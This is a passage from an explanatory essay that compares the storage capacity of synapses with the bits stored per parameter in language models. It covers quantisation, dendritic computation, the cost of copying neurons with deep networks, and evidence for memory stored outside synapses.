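where n is the number of inputs. A neuron with 7,000 synapses would store only 0.0018 bits in each and recognise about a dozen recent patterns. Sparse patterns improve this. If 0.5% of the inputs are active at a time, the neuron stores 0.013 bits per synapse and recognises about 90 patterns.

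Giving each synapse more possible strengths increases storage at first, but the gain soon levels off. Even a synapse with unlimited possible strengths stores only 0.11 bits in this test, and Willshaw's network stores the same amount per synapse under the best conditions. So the drop from 0.69 to 0.11 comes mostly from testing for a yes-or-no answer instead of a whole pattern. The further drop as the number of inputs grows comes from overwriting, but hidden states like those in Benna and Fusi's model could avoid most of it.

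All these figures divide a network's total capacity by its number of synapses. Fan and Mysore (2024) object in *Quantifying information stored in synaptic connections rather than in firing activities* that this treats synapses as equal and ignores what they store together. In the simple memory networks they analysed, the synapses jointly held more information about a stored pattern than the sum of what each held alone. This joint storage can't raise the total above the synapses' combined capacity, but examining synapses one at a time could miss some of what they store.

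### Bits per parameter in language models

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained language models on made-up biographies of up to 20 million people. Each person had a random birth date, birth city, university, subject and employer, which together amount to about 47 bits. The models stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, so one person's details took up about 23 parameters. When each fact appeared only 100 times, the models stored 1 bit per parameter.

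The network's design made little difference to storage once the information had appeared 1,000 times in training. But when seven-eighths of the training text was junk, models that had seen the useful information 100 times stored only one-twentieth as much of it as they did without the junk. When a special token marked the useful text, they stored half as much.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) report the higher figure of 3.6 bits in *How much do language models memorize?*. They trained GPT-style models with 100,000 to 20 million parameters on random sequences of 64 tokens, with each token drawn from 2,048 possibilities. Each token therefore carries 11 bits, and each sequence carries 704 bits. Suppose a trained model gives the correct next token a probability of 1/2 instead of 1/2,048. Recording that token with the model's help would take one bit instead of 11, so the model has memorised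 10 bits.

Morris and colleagues added up these savings and enlarged the dataset until the total stopped rising. For a model with 6.86 million parameters, the total levelled off at 25.1 million bits, the content of about 36,000 sequences. This is 3.65 bits per parameter.

The models with 16-bit weights stored an average of 3.5 bits per parameter, with individual results from 2.9 to 3.9. Using 32-bit weights raised the average only to 3.8, so extra precision again added little. The models also exceeded the perceptron's limit of 2 bits, which applies only to a single layer of weights. That limit may not apply to the brain either, since signals there pass through many neurons in succession. The models' true capacity could be higher still, because training may not find the best possible weights.

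Three measurements from 2026 are lower:

- Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, adapted the method of Morris and colleagues to small two-layer models that memorised random labels. They found 0.79 bits per parameter.
- Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026), in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, trained models on 100,000 random strings of 100 bits, some of which appeared much more often than others. They found 0.5 to 1 bit per parameter. They credited a model with a whole string once it predicted 90% of the bits correctly, and with nothing below that.
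- Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, searched for the smallest model that could learn a set of random facts perfectly. They found 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter for all but the smallest sets.

Basareh and colleagues argue that earlier studies trained their models too briefly and with too little tuning. Basareh's team showed its models each fact up to 40,000 times and adjusted settings that other teams had left fixed. When the team tuned only the learning rate and batch size, the models needed far more parameters as the number of facts grew.

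The results also depend heavily on which parameters are counted. The largest set had 49,920 facts, which contain about 700,000 bits. The model had only 4,617 parameters outside the table of numbers that represent each word. Storing all the facts in those parameters would require about 150 bits per parameter, far more than a parameter can hold. The table, which had 99% of all the parameters, must therefore have held most of the information.

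The lower results don't rule out 3.6 bits per parameter, since each shows only what one model and training method achieved. The tests also differed, with Morris and colleagues giving credit for partial knowledge and Basareh and colleagues requiring every answer to be right. An estimate of 2 to 4 bits per parameter seems reasonable for frequently repeated material and careful training, but the capacity is lower for facts that a model rarely sees.

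### Why models can run on rounded weights

A weight that contributes only 2 to 4 bits of recall may not need 16 bits of memory. Engineers save memory by quantisation, which replaces each trained weight with the nearest of a small set of values. Four bits allow 16 values. If these run from −0.8 to 0.7 in steps of 0.1, a weight of 0.337 becomes 0.3.

Rounding the weights introduces many small errors, but they partly cancel, which limits the damage. Suppose the weights follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and the 16 values available with 4 bits are spread evenly from −3σ to 3σ. The steps are then 0.4σ wide, and a typical rounding error is 0.4σ/√12, or about 0.12σ. Over many inputs, these errors add up in the same random way as the weights' own contributions, so a neuron's output is off by about 12% of its usual size. With 8 bits, the error is 0.7%.

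Allen-Zhu and Li found that rounding parameters to 8 bits erased none of the facts their models had stored, while rounding to 4 bits cut capacity from 2 bits per parameter to 0.7. Those models were nearly full of facts that they could not infer from the rest of the text. An ordinary model may have more spare capacity, and Morris and colleagues mention work in which models with fewer than 2 bits per weight kept much of their usefulness.

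A model can lose some of its stored information and still work. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) found that small, heavily quantised models still wrote rare words that they could no longer define. It suggests that rare words are affected because a model stores them with less redundancy.

Some models use only the weights −1, 0 and +1, which take log2(3) ≈ 1.58 bits each. Training them requires more precision than running them. A single training step might change a weight by 0.0001, and rounding to the nearest of the three values would erase that change. Without rounding at each step, 5,000 such changes in the same direction would add up to 0.5, enough to move the weight from 0 to +1. Developers therefore usually keep a precise copy of each weight during training and use the rounded version to calculate the model's answers. They can discard the precise copy once training ends.

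A synapse with only two strengths has the same problem, because it can't change by a small amount. Barrett and van Rossum's model neuron gets around this by making each change a matter of probability. With 7,000 inputs, half of them active, it does best if each synapse that ought to change has only an 8% probability of doing so. The hidden variables in Benna and Fusi's model work more like the precise copy, because they let small changes accumulate before there is a lasting change in the visible strength.

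### From bits to parameters per synapse

A popular argument for counting one parameter per synapse is that a synapse holds about five bits, while a weight can be compressed to 8 or even 4 bits without much loss of performance. This compares storage with storage, but the result depends on how far engineers compress the weights. A 4.7-bit synapse stores about as much as 0.3 of a 16-bit weight, 0.6 of an 8-bit weight, 1.2 4-bit weights, or 3 three-valued weights. Better compression would therefore raise the number of parameters needed to match a brain's storage, even if neither the brain nor the model could do anything new.

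Comparing a synapse's storage capacity with the amount of information that can be recalled per parameter avoids that problem. The table shows three possible values for a synapse's capacity, divided separately by the 3.6 bits per parameter from Morris and colleagues and the 2 bits per parameter from Allen-Zhu and Li.

| Bits per synapse | Where the figure comes from | Parameters per synapse at 3.6 bits | Parameters per synapse at 2 bits |
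|---|---|---|---|
| 4.7 | 26 sizes in the rat hippocampus | 1.3 | 2.4 |
| 1 | two equally common strengths | 0.28 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | recognition by a neuron with few inputs | 0.03 | 0.05 |

But these ratios compare a physical limit with measured recall. A synapse could hold at most 4.7 bits, while 3.6 bits per parameter is the amount recovered from trained models. A 16-bit weight can hold 16 bits, so using physical limits for both would make a synapse equivalent to 0.29 parameters instead of 1.3. Using recall for both would also lower the ratio, unless the brain can retrieve nearly everything its synapses can hold.

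The figure of 0.03 has the opposite problem. Barrett and van Rossum's neuron is shown each pattern once and then keeps receiving new ones. Morris and colleagues trained each model on about two billion sequences in total, so a dataset just large enough to fill their 6.86-million-parameter model would have been repeated about 57,000 times.

Artificial networks also forget. When Nguyen and colleagues switched their models to a new set of strings, the models lost the original ones, although the largest could by then memorise some new strings after seeing them once. A model that had to learn everything in order and in one pass would probably recall far less than 3.6 bits per parameter, which would make each synapse equivalent to more than 0.03 parameters.

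Nobody can fill a brain with random sequences and measure how much it recalls, so a fairer comparison keeps the network and the test the same and changes only the precision of the weights. In a perceptron with ideal learning, a synapse with two strengths can store about 0.4 times as much as a continuous weight (0.83/2), and a synapse with 26 strengths can store between 0.4 and 1 times as much.

This comparison assumes that the brain learns as well as possible and that synapses keep the strengths they learn. If random drift leaves only 0.2 bits of information about a synapse's history in its strength, as some of the cortical measurements suggest, the synapse would store at most a tenth as much as a continuous weight.

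## Computation in dendrites

A perceptron adds up its weighted inputs, so the arrangement of its synapses doesn't matter. In a real neuron, a dendritic branch can respond much more strongly when several neighbouring synapses are active at once than when the same synapses are active separately. This may well increase the computation needed to imitate a synapse, but dendrites seem to add few learned variables. That is a reason to doubt the inference some people make that one neuron is equivalent to a whole artificial network, and a synapse therefore to thousands of parameters.

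### How a branch responds to its inputs

Neighbouring synapses can weaken each other's effects. When AMPA receptors open, the negative voltage inside the cell draws positive ions in. Once one synapse has raised the voltage of a branch, this pull is weaker, so a second synapse nearby adds less than it would alone.

NMDA receptors have the opposite effect. Since rising voltage removes their magnesium block, activity at one synapse helps to open the receptors at its neighbours. Li, Sun and Zang (2026), in *Neuronal XOR computation requires temporally activated synaptic information*, use this formula for the unblocked fraction at a voltage of V millivolts:

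G = 1 / (1 + exp(−0.077 V) / 3.57)

G is 0.011 at −75 millivolts, the model's resting voltage, and about 13 times higher, 0.14, at −40 millivolts. The extra current raises the voltage further, which unblocks more receptors. If enough synapses are active, this feedback produces an NMDA spike, a large rise in voltage confined to part of the dendrite.

Dendrites can also produce spikes through sodium and calcium channels. In the large pyramidal neurons of layer 5, deep in the cortex, the apical dendrite can produce a calcium spike that lasts much longer than an ordinary spike. Some dendritic spikes make the whole neuron fire, while others fade before they reach the cell body.

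How synapses combine depends on their timing as well as their position. In Li and colleagues' simulations, synapses with both AMPA and NMDA receptors had a combined effect greater than the sum of their separate effects when they fired at scattered times, but mostly less than the sum when they all fired at once. This was true whether the synapses were clustered or spread over several branches.

### One layer or two

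The usual artificial neuron is a point neuron, which has no branches:

y = g(Σ w_i x_i)

In 2003 Panayiota Poirazi, Terrence Brannon and Bartlett Mel proposed a neuron with two layers:

y = g(Σ_j a_j s(Σ_(i on branch j) w_i x_i))

Each branch adds up its own inputs and applies a nonlinear function s to the sum. The cell body then adds up the branches' outputs, weighting branch j by a_j. The review *Dendrites and Efficiency* explains that the branches act as a hidden layer and the cell body as an output layer.

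Suppose every w and a is 1, s squares its input, and the neuron fires if the total reaches 3. Two active inputs on the same branch give (1 + 1)² = 4, so the neuron fires. On separate branches they give 1² + 1² = 2, so it doesn't. A point neuron would receive a total of 2 in both cases.

Carlsmith's table of attempts to predict how neurons behave lists the two-layer model as explaining 94% of the variance in a detailed simulation of a pyramidal neuron, compared with 82% for a single layer. The second layer helps, but a weighted sum already explains most of the variance. Balázs Ujfalussy and colleagues, also listed in the table, used input patterns like those in a living brain. They found that a linear sum followed by one nonlinear function for the whole dendrite predicted the neuron's voltage with more than 90% accuracy.

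### Copying a cortical neuron with a deep network

Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020), in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, found that copying a neuron accurately required a much bigger network. They used a detailed simulation of a rat's layer 5 pyramidal neuron, which solves thousands of equations for the voltages and ion channels along the neuron's branches. They sent random spikes to the simulated neuron's 1,278 synapses and trained artificial networks to predict, from those spikes alone, whether it would fire in each millisecond.

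In a trial run, a network with one hidden unit was enough to copy a simple neuron model that only adds up inputs and lets their effects fade. Ordinary fully connected networks failed to copy the pyramidal neuron, but a temporal convolutional network with seven layers of 128 units succeeded. This type of network slides the same filters along the recent history of spikes.

This network assigned a higher spike probability to a millisecond in which the neuron fired than to one in which it didn't in 99.1% of such comparisons. It also explained 94.6% of the variance in the cell body's voltage. The journal version, *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), reports that five to eight layers are necessary.

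Most of that depth was due to NMDA receptors. When Beniaguev and colleagues removed them and left only AMPA receptors at the excitatory synapses, a network with one hidden layer of 128 units did just as well. For a single branch with nine NMDA synapses, four hidden units were enough.

Human neurons may be even harder to copy. The review *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* reports that networks of a given size predict human neurons from layers 2 and 3 less accurately than the corresponding rat neurons. It attributes the difference to larger, more complex dendrites and a steeper NMDA response.

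### Exclusive or in a human dendrite

Exclusive or (XOR) is true when exactly one of two inputs is on. A point neuron that fires when its total input exceeds a threshold can't compute this. It must stay silent when both inputs are off, so the threshold can't be negative. Each input alone must exceed the threshold, so the two together also exceed it, and the neuron wrongly fires when both are on.

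Gidon, Zolnik and colleagues (2020), in *Dendritic action potentials and computation in human layer 2/3 cortical neurons*, found a type of dendritic spike that could get around this. They recorded from slices of cortex that surgeons had removed from patients with epilepsy or tumours. Injecting current into a dendrite produced calcium spikes that were largest when the current only just reached the threshold. A current about 40% above the threshold reduced them to roughly a third of their full size.

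These spikes triggered firing at the cell body in 17 of 37 neurons. Twelve of those neurons produced them repeatedly, and in four of the twelve, a stronger current into the dendrite made the cell body fire less.

The team demonstrated XOR only in a computer model. Two groups of 25 synapses connected to the same part of a dendrite. Either group alone triggered a full calcium spike, but both together raised the input above the level that produces the largest spike, so the spike shrank. Team member Matthew Larkum said in an ECN Berlin article that researchers still lacked information about how these dendrites work when the whole brain is active.

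Li and colleagues used models of three human neurons to test whether a neuron can still compute XOR when its input is irregular. The models computed XOR when synapses fired at random times, whether the synapses were clustered or spread out, but failed when all the synapses in a group fired at once. Because Li's team took the models' description of the calcium spike from Gidon's team, the results don't independently confirm that real neurons compute XOR.

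An ordinary artificial network can compute XOR with two hidden units and one output unit, which takes six weights and three thresholds. The dendrite's unusual response comes from its ion channels, and experience may have set only the strengths of its two inputs, so we can't conclude that the dendrite has nine learned variables.

### Is a neuron worth millions of parameters?

St Jules (2021), in *It takes 5 layers and 1000 artificial neurons to simulate a single biological neuron*, concluded from Beniaguev's result that if copying one neuron takes about 1,000 artificial ones, earlier comparisons have probably underestimated the computational power of animal brains. ELSC's *In the Spotlight*, a summary from the brain research centre where Beniaguev worked, puts the number at 600 to 900 and leaves open how much of this complexity the brain uses.

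According to *Parallel functional architectures within a single dendritic tree*, the seven-layer network has 9.2 million parameters, or about 7,200 for each of the neuron's 1,278 synapses. At that rate, a brain with 3 × 10^14 synapses would correspond to a model with about 2 × 10^18 parameters.

However, this number depends heavily on the type of network doing the copying. Beniaguev and colleagues warned that theirs was only an upper bound and released their data so that others could look for smaller ones. Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues (2023), in *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*, did so with a design closer to a real neuron. It keeps a small set of internal values that fade at different rates, much as a neuron's voltage and chemical concentrations do. In one version, the network first adds up neighbouring synapses, as a branch would. All the networks below reached about the same accuracy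 at predicting spikes:

| Network copying the neuron | Parameters | Parameters per synapse |
|---|---|---|
| Temporal convolutional network | 9,200,000 | 7,200 |
| LSTM, a standard network with memory | 266,000 | 210 |
| Leaky memory neuron | 53,000 | 41 |
| Leaky memory neuron with branches | 8,000 | 6 |

The number of parameters can also go up for reasons unrelated to the neuron. *Parallel functional architectures within a single dendritic tree* describes a four-layer convolutional network with 31 million parameters, trained to copy another simulated neuron. The network is this large mainly because it divides time into steps of 0.2 milliseconds instead of 1 millisecond.

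Even six parameters per synapse would overstate how much the neuron has learned. In Beniaguev's simulation, every excitatory synapse had the same strength, and so did every inhibitory one. The neuron had learned nothing, but the network still needed 9.2 million parameters to copy it. Those parameters describe how voltage spreads along the branches and how the channels respond.

Other neurons of the same type obey the same physics, so they could share most of these parameters. Beniaguev and colleagues similarly suggest that learning changes only the input layer of the equivalent network while the deeper weights stay fixed. If the brain had 1,000 types of neuron and each type needed its own network of 9.2 million parameters, that would add 9.2 billion parameters, or 0.00003 per synapse.

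Neurons of the same type differ in the shape of their branches, and an exact copy of a particular brain would have to include those shapes. But a shape that results from genes or chance is not learned, so it resembles a random weight that training never changes.

The inference also assumes that a neuron can do whatever the network copying it can do. Carlsmith points out that predicting a hurricane may take a supercomputer, but that doesn't mean the hurricane could do the supercomputer's other work. Beniaguev and colleagues proposed testing the assumption directly by teaching a single neuron to recognise handwritten digits. Carlsmith thought success would be very strong evidence that neurons are more powerful than simple models allow. Paul Christiano told Carlsmith he was very sceptical that a neuron could do it.

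### What it costs to imitate a spike

Sharing parameters saves memory but not computation, because a simulation must still apply them to every neuron separately. The seven-layer network uses each of its 9.2 million parameters once for every simulated millisecond. At 2 FLOP per use, that is about 2 × 10^10 FLOP per second for one neuron. Carlsmith multiplied this by 10^11 neurons to get 2 × 10^21 FLOP per second for the brain, two million times Cotra's central estimate. If 10^14 spikes reach synapses each second, that is 20 million FLOP for each one.

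Cotra's method would convert that much computation into about 6 × 10^20 parameters, or two million per synapse. Almost all of that increase would come from physics that is present in a neuron even before it learns anything.

Carlsmith's own range of 1 to 100 FLOP per spike is far lower. Its upper end covers Sarpeshkar's estimate of 40 and leaves some margin for random release and other complications.

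Dario Amodei, then an adviser to Open Philanthropy, argued that dendrites needn't add much to the computation required to model a neuron. Dendrites form a tree, so each input joins the rest at only one place, and there can't be more branch functions than inputs. In Carlsmith's example, a point neuron with 1,000 inputs takes 1,000 FLOP for the additions and 10 for its nonlinear function. Dividing the inputs among ten branches, each with its own function, raises the total from 1,010 to 1,120. Even having as many functions as inputs would add only about 11 times the original total.

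That limit applies if the simulation processes every input at every time step. Carlsmith's estimate counts only the spikes that arrive, which greatly reduces the computation for the inputs but not necessarily for the branches. With 1,000 inputs that each receive one spike a second, the additions take 1,000 FLOP per second. Recalculating 100 branches every millisecond, at 10 FLOP each, takes a million FLOP per second. Carlsmith thought dendrites were probably the largest source of uncertainty about how much computation it takes to work out when a neuron fires, although he found simple models fairly persuasive.

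Some people think even one FLOP per spike is too high an estimate. An accurate physical model of a transistor has dozens of adjustable parameters, but in a computer chip the transistor works as a simple switch. A dendritic branch could similarly perform a simple operation despite its complicated physical details. It computes AND if it responds only when several inputs are active together, and OR if any one of them is enough. Operations like these could require much less than one FLOP per spike.

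This analogy is hard to apply because nobody knows which details of dendrites can be ignored. Engineers know this for transistors because they designed them to be switches. Carlsmith cites recordings from living animals in which dendrites produced spikes five to ten times as often as cell bodies. Spikes use a lot of energy, so they probably have some function, but it may be a simple one, since a branch that computed only AND and OR would need them too.

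### What a branch can learn

Dendrites could add learned variables if experience chooses which branch a synapse sits on. Poirazi and Mel, in *Memory Capacity of Linear vs. Nonlinear Models of Dendritic Integration*, calculated how much this choice might be worth. Their neuron has m branches with k synapses each, all of strength 1, and each synapse can connect to any of d inputs. If the neuron simply adds up its s = mk synapses, only the number from each input matters. There are then

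(s + d − 1 choose s)

arrangements that can produce different responses. If each branch has its own nonlinear function, the number is

(b + m − 1 choose m), where b = (k + d − 1 choose k)

and b is the number of ways to fill one branch.

With two inputs, A and B, and two branches of two synapses each, the simple neuron has five different arrangements, from no synapses for A to all four. The branched neuron has six, because putting both A synapses on one branch and both B synapses on the other differs from putting one A and one B synapse on each branch. If branches square their input, A alone produces 2² = 4 in the first case and 1² + 1² = 2 in the second.

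The gap widens in larger neurons. Poirazi and Mel predicted that a neuron with 10,000 synapses and 400 inputs would have up to 23 times as much capacity with branches as without. The formulas give 5.6 bits per synapse for 1,000 branches of ten synapses each, compared with 0.24 without branches. Poirazi and Mel then trained both kinds of neuron to give randomly assigned yes-or-no answers to input patterns, by repeatedly replacing synapses that performed badly. The branched neuron learned up to 15 times as many patterns.

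Much of this gain arises because the simple neuron is inefficient in this case. It has 25 synapses for each input, and only their total matters. In the human cortex sample described earlier, an axon made only 1.04 to 1.6 synapses on each neuron it reached. With 10,000 inputs, and so one synapse per input on average, the same formulas give 10.3 bits with branches and 2.0 without, which reduces the gain from 23-fold to about fivefold.

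The calculation also allows any input to reach any branch. In real tissue, Stepanyants and colleagues found only about three to eight possible places for each actual synapse, depending on the region. Their estimate of roughly 3 to 4 bits for wiring already includes the choice among those places, so adding Poirazi and Mel's figure would count that choice twice. Dendrites make the wiring estimate more plausible, because moving a synapse along an axon to another branch may change the neuron's response even if the input stays the same.

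In *Synaptic clustering emerges from learning and supports covariance discrimination*, Jones, Richards and colleagues (2026) tested whether training would make use of a synapse's position. They built four artificial neurons with branches and gave them 200 inputs. The right answer depended on which inputs tended to rise and fall together, so no single input was enough to determine it. During training, synapses whose strength fell almost to zero moved to random new places.

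The neurons did well only when they had both nonlinear branches and movable synapses. Related inputs gathered on the same branches, and shuffling the learned connections afterwards reduced accuracy. The shuffle changed more than the clusters, so the experiment doesn't show how much the clusters contributed. Jones and colleagues also used gradient descent, which gives each synapse a more precise correction than the brain is known to provide.

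It is unclear whether brains store much information by rewiring. Chklovskii, Mel and Svoboda thought rewiring could substantially increase storage capacity, but would slow learning and require more elaborate biological machinery. Bozelos and Poirazi (2017), in *Impact of structural plasticity on memory capacity*, noted that little was known about how such changes affect memory.

Experience can also change a branch as a whole. In 2008 Attila Losonczy and colleagues found that activity can alter how strongly spikes in a particular branch affect the cell body. In the two-layer equation, this would make a_j a learned variable. But neurons have far fewer branches than synapses. A neuron with 7,000 synapses and 100 branches would gain 100 learned variables, or about 0.014 per synapse. If experience also set each branch's threshold separately, the gain would be about 0.03 per synapse.

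### Artificial networks with dendrites

If dendrites make each connection more useful, a network with dendrites should need fewer parameters to do the same job. In *Dendrites endow artificial neural networks with accurate, robust and parameter-efficient learning* (2024, published in *Nature Communications* in 2025), Chavlis and Poirazi found this on several image recognition tasks. Their networks, whose branches each receive only some of the inputs, were more accurate than ordinary networks with significantly more trainable parameters. They were also less prone to memorising the training images instead of learning general patterns.

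Some of the saving may come from fewer connections. If 1,000 units each receive all 784 pixels in a small image, they need 784,000 weights. If each receives only 16 pixels, they need 16,000. If the smaller network performed equally well, each of its weights would be equivalent to 49 in the larger one. In the same way, a synapse could be equivalent to many parameters in a fully connected network. But developers could also use the sparse design, and each weight in the smaller network would then be equivalent to only one of theirs.

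Adding dendrites doesn't always save parameters. *NSPDI-SNN* (2025) notes that the common approach of adding nonlinear calculations to how a unit combines its inputs can improve results but greatly increases both parameters and computation. *Dendritic Convolution for Noise Image Recognition* (2025) applies dendrite-like processing from the first stage of extracting image features, whereas it observes that most earlier designs changed only a network's overall structure.

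In some tests, extra parameters can't make up for the lack of dendrites. *Avoiding Catastrophe* used rewards to train networks on several tasks at once. A network with dendrites and sparse activity far outperformed an ordinary one with 500,000 more parameters. *Avoiding Catastrophe* argues that more hidden units wouldn't help, because what the ordinary network learns for one task interferes with the others. If that is right, no ratio of parameters to synapses would describe the difference.

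Dendrites may also have benefits largely unrelated to storage. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* argues that these nonlinearities reduce the cost of sending signals between neurons. *Dendritic structure enables powerful plasticity* (2026) argues that separate compartments are necessary for powerful learning that uses only information available at the synapse. In some of the models it reviews, one part of the dendrite carries an error signal while the rest handles ordinary input. This might let the brain train its synapses more effectively than simple spike-timing rules allow, without adding variables to train.

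## Memory that may be stored outside synapses

The estimates so far assume that a brain stores everything it learns in its synapses, whether in their strengths, their hidden states or the choice of which neurons they connect. A minority of neuroscientists think that some memories are stored in molecules inside neurons instead. Others have suggested that some are stored in astrocytes, cells that wrap around synapses but don't fire spikes. Depending on which view is right, a synapse count could leave out almost nothing or most of what a brain can learn.

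### Gallistel's argument

The psychologist Randy Gallistel starts from what animals remember. A desert ant may wander over a salt pan for more than an hour, covering over 1,200 metres, and then head straight home once it finds food. As Gallistel (2021), in *The physical basis of memory*, explains, the ant keeps track of its position by adding up its steps. If a step has length d in compass direction θ, measured from north, the ant's distances east (x) and north (y) of its nest change by

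Δx = d sin θ

Δy = d cos θ

An ant that ends up 40 metres east and 30 metres north of its nest has to walk 50 metres back. To find the way, it needs running totals of how far east and north it has gone, and these totals must not decay. If it is to return to a food source later, it also has to remember what the totals were when it was there.

Gallistel thinks synaptic strengths are poorly suited to storing such quantities. A strong connection can make one thought lead to another, but it doesn't specify a distance or a duration. In *The Coding Question* (2017), he adds that nobody has proposed a code for writing numbers into synapses and reading them back. Cells already contain molecules with a good code, DNA and RNA. Each nucleotide, or unit, in a strand holds 2 bits, so ten of them could distinguish about a million durations. Gallistel doesn't claim to know which molecule holds memories,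 but he expects it to be inside the cell, where incoming spikes can cause its contents to be read.

The argument makes a good case that brains store quantities, but a weaker one that synapses can't store them. Allen-Zhu and Li trained language models that memorised birth dates, which are numbers, in ordinary weights. No single weight needs to hold a date, because the network as a whole can produce it when given the person's name. A brain could similarly represent 200 milliseconds by activity in one group of neurons and 300 milliseconds by activity in another. It could then learn a duration by strengthening the synapses from neurons that respond to a sound to the group that represents that duration.

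In *Remembering the "when"*, Brea, Modirshanechi and colleagues (2026) built models in which ordinary synaptic learning lets a network work out how long ago something happened. In a simulation, this would let a food-storing bird remember what it hid, where and when. *Dead Reckoning in the Desert Ant* also defends neural network explanations of the ant's navigation, although it accepts that something like Gallistel's claim must be right for more sophisticated thinking.

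### A neuron that learned a duration

Gallistel relies most heavily on an experiment on blinking. If a harmless stimulus repeatedly comes a fixed time before a threat to the eye, an animal learns to blink just before the threat. Purkinje cells in the cerebellum normally fire all the time, which suppresses the blink. After training, they pause at the right moment, and the animal blinks.

*Flow of Time* describes one explanation, in which the timing comes from the network that feeds the Purkinje cell. A stimulus sets off changing activity in a large population of granule cells, so different cells are active after 100 milliseconds than after 200. The Purkinje cell could then learn a duration just by changing the strength of its synapses from the granule cells active at the right time.

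In *Memory trace and timing mechanism localized to cerebellar Purkinje cells* (2014), Fredrik Johansson and colleagues at Lund University tested whether the Purkinje cell needs this help. Johansson's *A Purkinje cell Timing Mechanism* (2015) gives a fuller account. The team used ferrets whose forebrains they had removed under anaesthetic. They bypassed the granule cell network by stimulating its output fibres directly, usually with 100 identical pulses a second. After a fixed interval, they stimulated the climbing fibre, which normally signals the threat to the eye. They repeated this every 15 seconds or so.

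The team recorded learned pauses in 23 cells, of which ten were trained with an interval of 150 milliseconds, seven with 200 and six with 300. The pause was deepest in the last 75 milliseconds before the expected climbing fibre signal. The 19 cells recorded before training either fired faster during the pulses or didn't react.

The timing of the pause didn't depend on how long the pulses lasted. In 15 of the cells, the pulses continued for 150 to 600 milliseconds after the trained interval, but the cells started firing again on time. A burst of only 17.5 milliseconds could also trigger a full pause. When Johansson retrained one cell from a 200-millisecond interval to a 350-millisecond one, it began to pause twice.

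Drug experiments gave some idea of the mechanism. Blocking the inhibitory neurons around the Purkinje cell left the pause largely intact, as did blocking the fast AMPA receptors. The pause shrank or disappeared when Johansson blocked mGluR7, a slower type of glutamate receptor, and shrank when he blocked a type of potassium channel that such receptors can open.

In *Quantitative properties of the creation and activation of a cell-intrinsic duration-encoding engram* (2022), Gallistel, Johansson and colleagues reanalysed recordings from the same laboratory one trial at a time. The largest set covered 106 cells in 54 ferrets, trained with pulses to a forepaw and intervals of 150 to 450 milliseconds. The pause was usually a single long gap between two spikes, and it started and ended later when the trained interval was longer.

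The time at which the pause ended varied from trial to trial, with a standard deviation of about 22% of the mean. If we assume that a single pause can distinguish two durations only when they differ by at least two standard deviations, or 44%, then about eight distinguishable durations fit between 0.1 and 2 seconds, the range in which animals learn to time a blink. By this estimate, the remembered duration carries about 3 bits, less than the 4.7 bits that Bartol and colleagues attributed to one synapse.

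The network explanation could still hold if the pulses also travelled backwards into the granule cells and set off a timing pattern there. Johansson considers this very unlikely, because a burst of 8 pulses and a train of 81 would have to set off the same pattern, and the continuing pulses would disrupt it. Even if a Purkinje cell can keep time alone, the network may still help it do so in an intact animal.

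The memory's location within the cell is less clear. *A biochemical mechanism for time-encoding memory formation within individual synapses* (Mandwal, Orlandi and colleagues, 2021) proposes that each synapse stores the duration chemically. The drug results don't rule this out, since mGluR7 receptors are located at the synapses. A Purkinje cell receives about 200,000 of these parallel fibre synapses, so it could store about 200,000 learned durations instead of one.

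Johansson suggests that the cell selects regulatory proteins that determine how quickly its potassium channels respond. This mechanism would be an adjustable timer, with no obvious way to store a distance or a location. The experiment gives good evidence that a neuron can learn something other than synaptic strength, but little evidence for Gallistel's general-purpose number store.

### Memory transfer between sea slugs

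Bédécarrats, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *RNA from Trained Aplysia Can Induce an Epigenetic Engram for Long-Term Sensitization*, tried to move a memory from one sea slug (*Aplysia*) to another. The slug withdraws its siphon, a small spout, when something touches it. After two days of electric shocks to the tail, slugs kept the siphon withdrawn for an average of 56 seconds after a light touch, compared with about 1 second for untrained slugs.

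The researchers extracted RNA from the nervous systems of both groups and injected it into slugs that had never been shocked. A day later, the seven that received RNA from trained slugs withdrew their siphons for an average of 38 seconds, compared with 5 seconds for the seven that received RNA from untrained slugs. A drug that blocks DNA methylation, the attachment of small chemical tags to DNA, prevented the effect. Seven slugs given the drug averaged 1.4 seconds, while three given only its solvent averaged 36 seconds.

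The RNA also changed the excitability of sensory neurons in a dish, which is how readily they fire for a given input. Neurons treated with RNA from trained slugs fired 57% more spikes in response to the same current than they had a day earlier, while those treated with RNA from untrained slugs fired 36% fewer. The RNA had no such effect on motor neurons or on the average strength of synapses between sensory and motor neurons, although 5 of 32 synapses more than doubled in strength after treatment with RNA from trained slugs and none did in the other groups.

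The review *Is plasticity of synapses the mechanism of long-term memory storage?* calls the transfer of memory between slugs by RNA the strongest challenge to the synaptic theory so far. But the donor slugs had learned only to react more strongly to touch. RNA could produce the same reaction in other slugs by making sensory neurons more excitable throughout the body, as a hormone might, without carrying any details of what happened to the donor. Transferring a learned link between a particular smell and a shock would be much harder to explain this way.

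The groups were also small, and the researchers don't know which RNA molecules were responsible or how they entered the neurons. Several laboratories reported memory transfer in the 1960s, but many attempts to repeat their results failed.

Excitability is easier to fit into a comparison with artificial networks. Most artificial neurons add a learned constant b, called a bias, to their weighted inputs:

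y = Σ w_i x_i + b

Raising the bias, b, makes an artificial neuron respond more readily to every input, as higher excitability does in a biological neuron. A bias is a parameter, but each neuron has only one. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 neurons has a million weights and 1,000 biases, so the biases add 0.1% to the parameter count.

### Recall without stronger synapses

In 2015 Tomás Ryan and others in Susumu Tonegawa's laboratory at MIT found that mice could recall a memory even though the usual strengthening of synapses had failed. They used a genetic method to make neurons respond to light if they had been active during learning. The mice then received foot shocks in a particular box, and immediately afterwards some received anisomycin, a drug that stops cells from making new proteins.

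The next day, the drugged mice froze in fear much less than the others when they returned to the box. After such training, the labelled neurons in the dentate gyrus normally have stronger incoming synapses and more dendritic spines than their neighbours. In the drugged mice, they did not. But when the researchers put the mice in a different box and shone light on these neurons, the drugged mice froze as much as the others. Mice that had never received a shock did not freeze in response to the light. A day later, the drugged mice still failed to recall the memory in the original box.

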